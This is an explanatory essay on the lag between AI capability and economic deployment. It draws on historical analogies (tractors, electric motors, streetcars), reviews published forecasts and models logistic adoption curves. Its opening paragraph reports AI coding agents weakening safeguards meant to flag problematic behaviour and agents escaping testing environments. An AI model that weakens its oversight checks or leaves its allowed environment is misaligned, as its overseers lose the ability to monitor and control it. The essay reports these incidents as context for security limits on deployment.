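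Security limits the use of AI agents in every kind of work. An agent can act only on the systems it can reach, and each additional permission increases the damage it can do. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. After an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company added monitoring and restricted its models' internet access. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents. EconoTimes is the source for all of these reports.

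Companies with less expertise than OpenAI have good reason to be cautious too. A faulty electric motor could injure a worker or stop one machine, but a faulty agent with access to a bank's accounts could make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed. More people will have to approve an agent's access as that access becomes more useful.

### Cheaper workers and changed jobs

Horses became cheaper as tractors spread, which gave some farmers a reason to keep their horses. Wages could fall too, but they have hardly fallen yet in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead. Pay for experienced staff is slow to fall, so lower wages are unlikely to delay AI as much as cheap horses and feed delayed the tractor in the South.

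People can also use the technology that competes with them. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two AI models and gave each eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5, the newer model, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task, and the person directed the work throughout. It shows that an hour of a skilled person's time can become more valuable as models improve, whereas tractors did not make a horse's time more valuable.

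Whether employers then keep as many people depends on how much more work they want done. OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. By that answer, six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without. A company with unlimited research ideas may keep all ten, but one that processes a fixed number of insurance claims may not.

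Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. This change is visible at the AI companies, and it resembles what happened to AT&T's remaining operators after the switch to dial. Supervision protects jobs only as long as it takes a lot of time. A test that let one person check the work of twenty agents would make each supervisor more productive and reduce the number employed.

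### Whether AI can install itself

Nearly all the delays described so far depend on people having to fit the new technology to the work. Second Thoughts argues that AI might instead adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies required employers to restructure jobs to suit the machine. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the program that connects it to a firm's records, convert the old files and draft instructions for the staff. If agents can do all the complementary investment, the delay could shrink to the time they need to do it.

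AI companies are the best place to test this, because they have the newest models, expert staff and work already done on computers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that implies a 10-90 lag of seven or eight months at most, compared with about seventeen years for the share of all American work hours in which people use generative AI.

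The comparison favours Anthropic in several ways. Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the index. Early growth is also a poor guide to what happens later, as Waymo's share of rides in San Francisco showed. Even so, the rise is faster than any displacement in the historical record above, and it happened without new buildings or a new generation of workers.

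The effect on the companies' output is smaller than the rise in use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A near doubling is large for a research organisation, but it also suggests that people, experiments or computing still limit progress considerably, even where agents do much of the work.

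Agents are also uneven at the work that installation requires. Their 25 percent success rate at OpenAI was for code that serves models to users, which is itself part of deploying AI. Installation also requires deciding how to tell whether a new system is working, and METR's staff found none of the tests that models designed useful. Anthropic describes how Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use, because the company had kept that decision for a person.

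Suppose an insurer needs twelve months to introduce AI for claims. It spends five months writing software and converting records, three finding out how staff handle unusual claims, and four on legal approval and a supervised trial. If AI agents did the software and records work ten times as fast, that work would take half a month, but the project would still take seven and a half. Agents that did it a hundred times as fast would save less than two more weeks.

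Agents might also shorten the other parts. An agent that could read every message and record at the insurer would learn much of what the staff know about unusual claims, so the obstacle would become getting permission to read that material. It could test its decisions on past claims before the trial begins. But records of past claims don't always show whether the staff decided correctly, and a regulator may still want to see new cases followed to their end.

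New companies may avoid some of these steps. A new insurer could start with AI agents, as North Carolina's new cotton mills started with electricity, and win customers from firms that are slower to change. Second Thoughts mentions nimble start-ups and countries with little regulation as possible early adopters. New companies can do this in software and much of office work, but a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one, and a new haulage company still has to buy its trucks.

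Self-installation therefore removes most of the delay only where the work is already on computers, a machine can check the results and one organisation controls the necessary permissions. Elsewhere it shortens only the technical work. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that programming skill will carry over to other fields, in which case agents could soon do more of the non-technical work. The failure on the METR tasks that require judgment is evidence against a quick transfer, though models have passed many such limits within a year or two.

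### Bottlenecks by type of work

The table rates how strongly each cause delays AI at the end of 2026, compared with the historical case in the first column. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above. Those for office work, which includes both data entry and negotiation, are the least certain. Licensed work covers only tasks the law reserves for professionals such as doctors and lawyers.

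| Cause of delay, with its historical case | Software | Office work | Licensed work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and reliability (tractors on corn farms) | Weaker | Similar | Stronger, because errors cost more | Similar |
| Cost against wages (tractors in the 1920s) | Weaker | Weaker for chatbots, similar for agents | Weaker | Similar |
| Old equipment (steam-driven factories) | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Similar |
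| Supply (electricity before 1914) | Similar, because agents need so much computing | Weaker | Weaker | Similar |
| Reorganisation and skills (mainframes) | Weaker | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Law, liability and security (motor trucks) | Stronger | Stronger | Much stronger | Stronger |
| The incumbent's response (cheaper horses and feed) | Similar | Similar | Stronger, because professions influence the rules | Similar |
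| Main bottleneck now | Checking the work | Reorganisation and access to records | Permission and liability | Reliability, then building the machines |

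## Forecasts of AI deployment and the lags they assume

Forecasters who look at the same bottlenecks disagree about whether AI will take years or decades to spread through the economy. They disagree partly about how fast AI systems will improve and partly about how long employers will take to use them. Published forecasts of when "human-level AI" will arrive usually cover only how fast the systems will improve.

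### Why some expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known argument for a long lag in AI deployment. It takes Schumpeter's three stages of invention, innovation and diffusion, and adds adoption before diffusion. For AI, invention means new methods such as large language models, innovation means products built on them, and diffusion may require changes to firms, laws and customs. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of innovation and people making simple apps for themselves as an example of early adoption.

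"AI as Normal Technology" argues that each stage between AI research and widespread use has its own speed limit, because developers learn much of what they need to fix from real use. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of trials. On this view, faster progress in AI research would not bring the economic effects forward by much.

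The evidence for this is good where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Their evidence for the rest of the economy is weaker. They cite David's account of electricity, but factories that electrified gained quickly, and offices that use AI have little of the trouble with power and old plants that made other factory owners wait.

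Second Thoughts sums up Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a prediction that there is no quick route to AI so general that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to keep humans in charge even when removing them is tempting. Part of the lag they expect therefore depends on a policy they recommend, and a country or company that rejected it could move faster. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they keep to their position and argue that instant access to AI tools does not make integrating them quick.

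In 2024 Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, compared AI with the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical engine in 1712, but about a century passed before engines moved ships and trains, because inventors first had to make engines that could turn a wheel, burn less fuel and weigh less. Farmers still ploughed with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine. Crawford guessed that the change to AI would take decades, which he considers fast because agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries.

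Brooks also expects deployment to take decades. When a reader asked him whether technology cycles were getting shorter, so that generative AI might need only ten years, he replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made about his earlier examples. His warning is reasonable, but it does not show how long the lag will be, and some past changes, such as the switch to electric streetcars, were quick.

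The longest totals also depend on a very early starting date. Newcomen's engine, one such starting point, was suitable only for pumping. Brooks traces the neural networks behind today's AI to a 1943 model of the neuron, which would make AI more than eighty years old. A rule that technologies take decades from their invention is therefore little help in estimating how many years remain.

### Why others expect a short lag

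In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls talk of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". Firms hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell who is good and a bad hire is expensive. Patel argues that an AI system as capable as a person would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could run more copies of a system it had already checked. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants find a place in a new economy almost at once and expects that human-level AI could do the same.

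According to Patel, current models cannot learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this, but her work includes many small tasks specific to her laboratory, and training a model for each one would not be worthwhile. Patel thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years, and he expects AI that can do nearly all knowledge work within ten to twenty. He expects a long wait for the capability but a short lag between its arrival and large economic effects, so his date for those effects may not be far from Crawford's.

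Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects both to come sooner. Patel put his own argument to Amodei in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. He expected AI to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years, and was 90 percent sure that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He thought AI would spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly.

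Amodei's best evidence is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which a developer can start using straight away. Start-ups still adopt such tools many months before large companies do, because large companies need lawyers and security staff to approve them and someone to set them up for everybody. Both groups get the same tool, so limits in what it can do explain little of the delay, unless it works less well on large companies' old code. The delay lasts only months, but Claude Code requires little reorganisation.

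Other products require larger changes at work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They also described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic benefits from quick adoption, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

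Tractors show how Patel and Amodei can both be partly right. They took about 35 years to supply 90 percent of farm power after the Fordson appeared in 1917, but only about 14 years after the design had settled, around 1938. Much of the apparent slowness came from waiting for a better machine, as Patel would expect, but farmers still took more than a decade to switch once they could buy one.

In September 2026 Amodei still thought that AI's potential had barely reached the economy and that firms needed more help to adopt it, according to *CEO de Anthropic revela qué porcentaje de las capacidades de la IA* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. A few days earlier he had argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models because he believed an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News'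 *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Such a slowdown would delay new capabilities, but firms could keep adopting existing models.

### Which forecasts include deployment

Surveys of AI researchers have moved towards earlier dates over the past decade, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which also warns that answers depend on how a question is framed. One of the most precise questions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026 the institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. To qualify, a system must be on sale and outperform that professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical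 tasks.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047. If the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century is included, the experts' forecast reaches a 50 percent chance in about 2057.

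These dates are for when AI could do the work. The definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the worker, and few employers would replace anyone at that price. A date for wide use would have to allow time for the price to fall and for firms to reorganise. But adding a full 10-90 lag to 2050 would overstate the delay, because by the time AI beats professionals in every occupation, it would already have been doing a lot of work in the easier ones for years.

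Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower capability, which they call the Automated Coder. An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model used to derive the date from METR's time horizons. They now prefer to derive it from how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, and they have also tried revenue. Both newer measures depend partly on deployment, but the forecast date is still for one ability inside one company.

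Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasting sites ask about narrow skills because these are easy to judge. Metaculus, for example, had a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depended on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95 percent chance of parity on this test by 2040, but that is weak evidence about whether AI will replace professionals.

LEAP also asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist, as measured by the St. Louis Fed's study or a similar one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 18 percent for 2030. The experts had expected 4 percent in 2025, and growth from there to 18 percent implies a 10-90 lag of about 13 years. The true figure at the end of 2025 was 5.7 percent, and growth from that level to 18 percent implies a lag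 of about 17 years, the same lag that the share's recent growth implies. Starting from 5.7 percent and keeping the experts' original growth rate gives about 24 percent in 2030. Traders in a small play-money market, Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, put the median between 20 and 25 percent and the chance that the share exceeds half at about 20 percent.

The panel was much more optimistic about driverless taxis. Their share of American ride-hailing trips was 0.27 percent in the last quarter of 2024, and the median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, who assumed the share would double every year and expected 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17.3 percent in 2030. He thought the other experts had paid too little attention to regulation and to the work of expanding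 city by city.

The table gives the 10-90 lag that each forecast implies on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Forecast | Implied 10-90 lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, 2026 | AI that beats professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 | None, a capability date |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | Share of work hours that AI assists | 18% in 2030 | 17 years from the actual 2025 level |
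| Todd, a writer on AI | Share of work hours that AI assists | 12% in 2027 | 11 years from the actual 2025 level |
| Mayland | Driverless share of ride-hailing trips | 17.3% in 2030 | 6 years |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025 | Driverless share of ride-hailing trips | 7.3% in 2027 | 4 years |

The experts expected robotaxis to spread about four times as fast as software that runs on existing computers, even though robotaxis need new cars and permits. One reason may be that robotaxis start from a share far below 1 percent, which can double many times before anyone notices a limit.

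Economists include the lag in their growth forecasts without giving its length. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even the moderate scenario includes AI that completes five-day coding tasks. But their forecasts for 2050 imply growth of only 2.5 percent a year, against about 2 percent in most official and private forecasts. In the rapid scenario they expected 3.5 percent. Some explained the small effect by noting that electricity, cars and PCs took decades to raise productivity.

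Narayanan and Kapoor repeat a simple calculation that makes the adoption rate explicit. If people use generative AI in 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, labour productivity is 0.125 to 0.875 percent higher. The assumption is that AI makes each assisted hour 25 percent more productive:

productivity gain = share of hours assisted × 0.25

The gain is 1.6 percent at the 6.3 percent of hours measured in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.5 percent at LEAP's 18 percent for 2030, so AI would add about 0.6 percentage points a year. The economists' forecasts exceed the usual ones by a similar amount, half a point, so their numbers are consistent with a lag of about 17 years. The formula covers only help with existing work, not unattended agents or any discoveries that AI makes.

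### How the forecasts have fared

More is known about the accuracy of recent forecasts of AI capability than of forecasts of AI use. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

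The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland gave AI only a 2 percent chance of success by 2027 because this rule can delay acceptance for years after a solution.

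Spending on AI also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was in fact earning around $65 billion. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the previous three years, to $9–10 billion, and that he expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026. By September, revenue had grown about sevenfold that year. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* suggests that AI companies deliberately publish low projections.

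Patel also expected AI revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and it now seems likely to reach that level years earlier. He wrote that AI companies earned far less than knowledge workers, who are paid tens of trillions of dollars a year, because models were far less capable. Revenue is probably ahead of his forecast both because models have become useful faster than he expected and because firms pay for AI that does not yet replace much work. A company that buys agents and keeps all its staff still adds to AI revenue.

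Todd reports no large effects on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. He was partly judging forecasters who, like him, had expected rapid progress, but he also lists his own misses, including estimates for two benchmarks that were much too low and a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may be too high.

*AI 2027* is a useful check because it forecast faster progress than almost any other scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026. Lengthening the scenario's timeline by a third to a half would have roughly matched progress so far.

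Forecasts of displacement have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five by August 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses include the prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and the prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that Hinton has conceded his error. The website picks the most publicized claims, so its list probably exaggerates how often forecasters are wrong.

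The site also marks as missed Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. Amodei told Patel that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers, and that people had wrongly taken it to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. Amodei had not specified whose code he meant. The prediction was about right for the fastest adopters and too early for the software industry as a whole.

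Driverless taxis are the clearest case so far of experts expecting deployment too soon. Mayland's yearly doubling gives a share of about 1.1 percent at the end of 2026, close to the Morningstar analyst's estimate of just under 1 percent. To meet the median expert's forecast, the share would have to rise more than sevenfold in 2027, but Waymo's rides have recently taken about a year to double.

### The same work in 2035 under different lags

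Suppose AI does 10 percent of some kind of work in 2026 and could eventually do all of it. If its share follows a logistic curve, the share in any later year depends only on the 10-90 lag. Over nine years, the odds grow by a factor of exp(4.39 × 9 / lag). With a lag of 15 years, they rise from 0.11 in 2026 to 1.55 in 2035, which is a share of 61 percent.

| 10-90 lag | Historical case | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 | Reaches 90% in |
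|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 years | Tractors' share of American farm power | 16% | 28% | 2058 |
| 26 years | Electric motors in American factories | 18% | 34% | 2052 |
| 15 years | Colour television in place of black and white | 26% | 61% | 2041 |
| 9 years | Electric streetcars in place of horsecars | 44% | 90% | 2035 |
| 5 years | Hybrid corn, near the fast end of its range | 79% | over 99% | 2031 |

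Each historical case resembles a different kind of AI deployment. Tractors took over many jobs, one after another, on millions of separately owned farms, so the full switch took longer than the switch for single jobs such as planting. This case is the best match for AI across all office work. Colour television replaced a product that did the same thing, as an AI translation service might replace an older one. Streetcar companies owned everything they had to change, as does an AI company that automates its own programming. Farmers bought seed every year and could switch without rebuilding anything, much like chatbot subscribers.

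AI's share of work in 2035 also depends on its starting share and its ceiling. If AI did 6.3 percent of the work in 2026 instead of 10, the 15-year curve would reach 48 percent in 2035 instead of 61. If AI started at 10 percent but could never do more than half of the work, the curve would reach 39 percent. The amount of work left for people also depends on total demand. If demand doubled by 2035 and AI did 61 percent of the work, people would do about 13 percent less work than in 2026.

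Growth forecasts depend heavily on the lag they assume. If AI assisted 10 percent of all work hours in 2026 and made each of those hours 25 percent more productive, it would add about 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2035 with a 32-year lag, about 1.3 points with a 15-year lag, and about 2.2 points with a 5-year lag.

A forecaster who is unsure which case applies might average the lags of 5, 15 and 32 years to get about 17 years, which gives AI a share of 52 percent in 2035. If the economy instead consists of equal amounts of fast, medium and slow work with these lags, AI's share in 2035 is the average of 99.7, 61 and 28 percent, or 63 percent. This combined share passes half in about 2032, compared with late 2034 for the 17-year curve. But it does not reach 90 percent until about 2049, six years later than the 17-year curve, because AI takes longer to spread through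 the slow work.

The average is even less useful to anyone affected. By 2035, AI would have automated almost all of the work in the fast group but less than a third in the slow group. The total would also mislead forecasters who looked only at its early growth, because the fast work would account for most of the increase from 2026 to 2030. A curve fitted to those years would predict that AI would automate the remaining work much sooner than it would.
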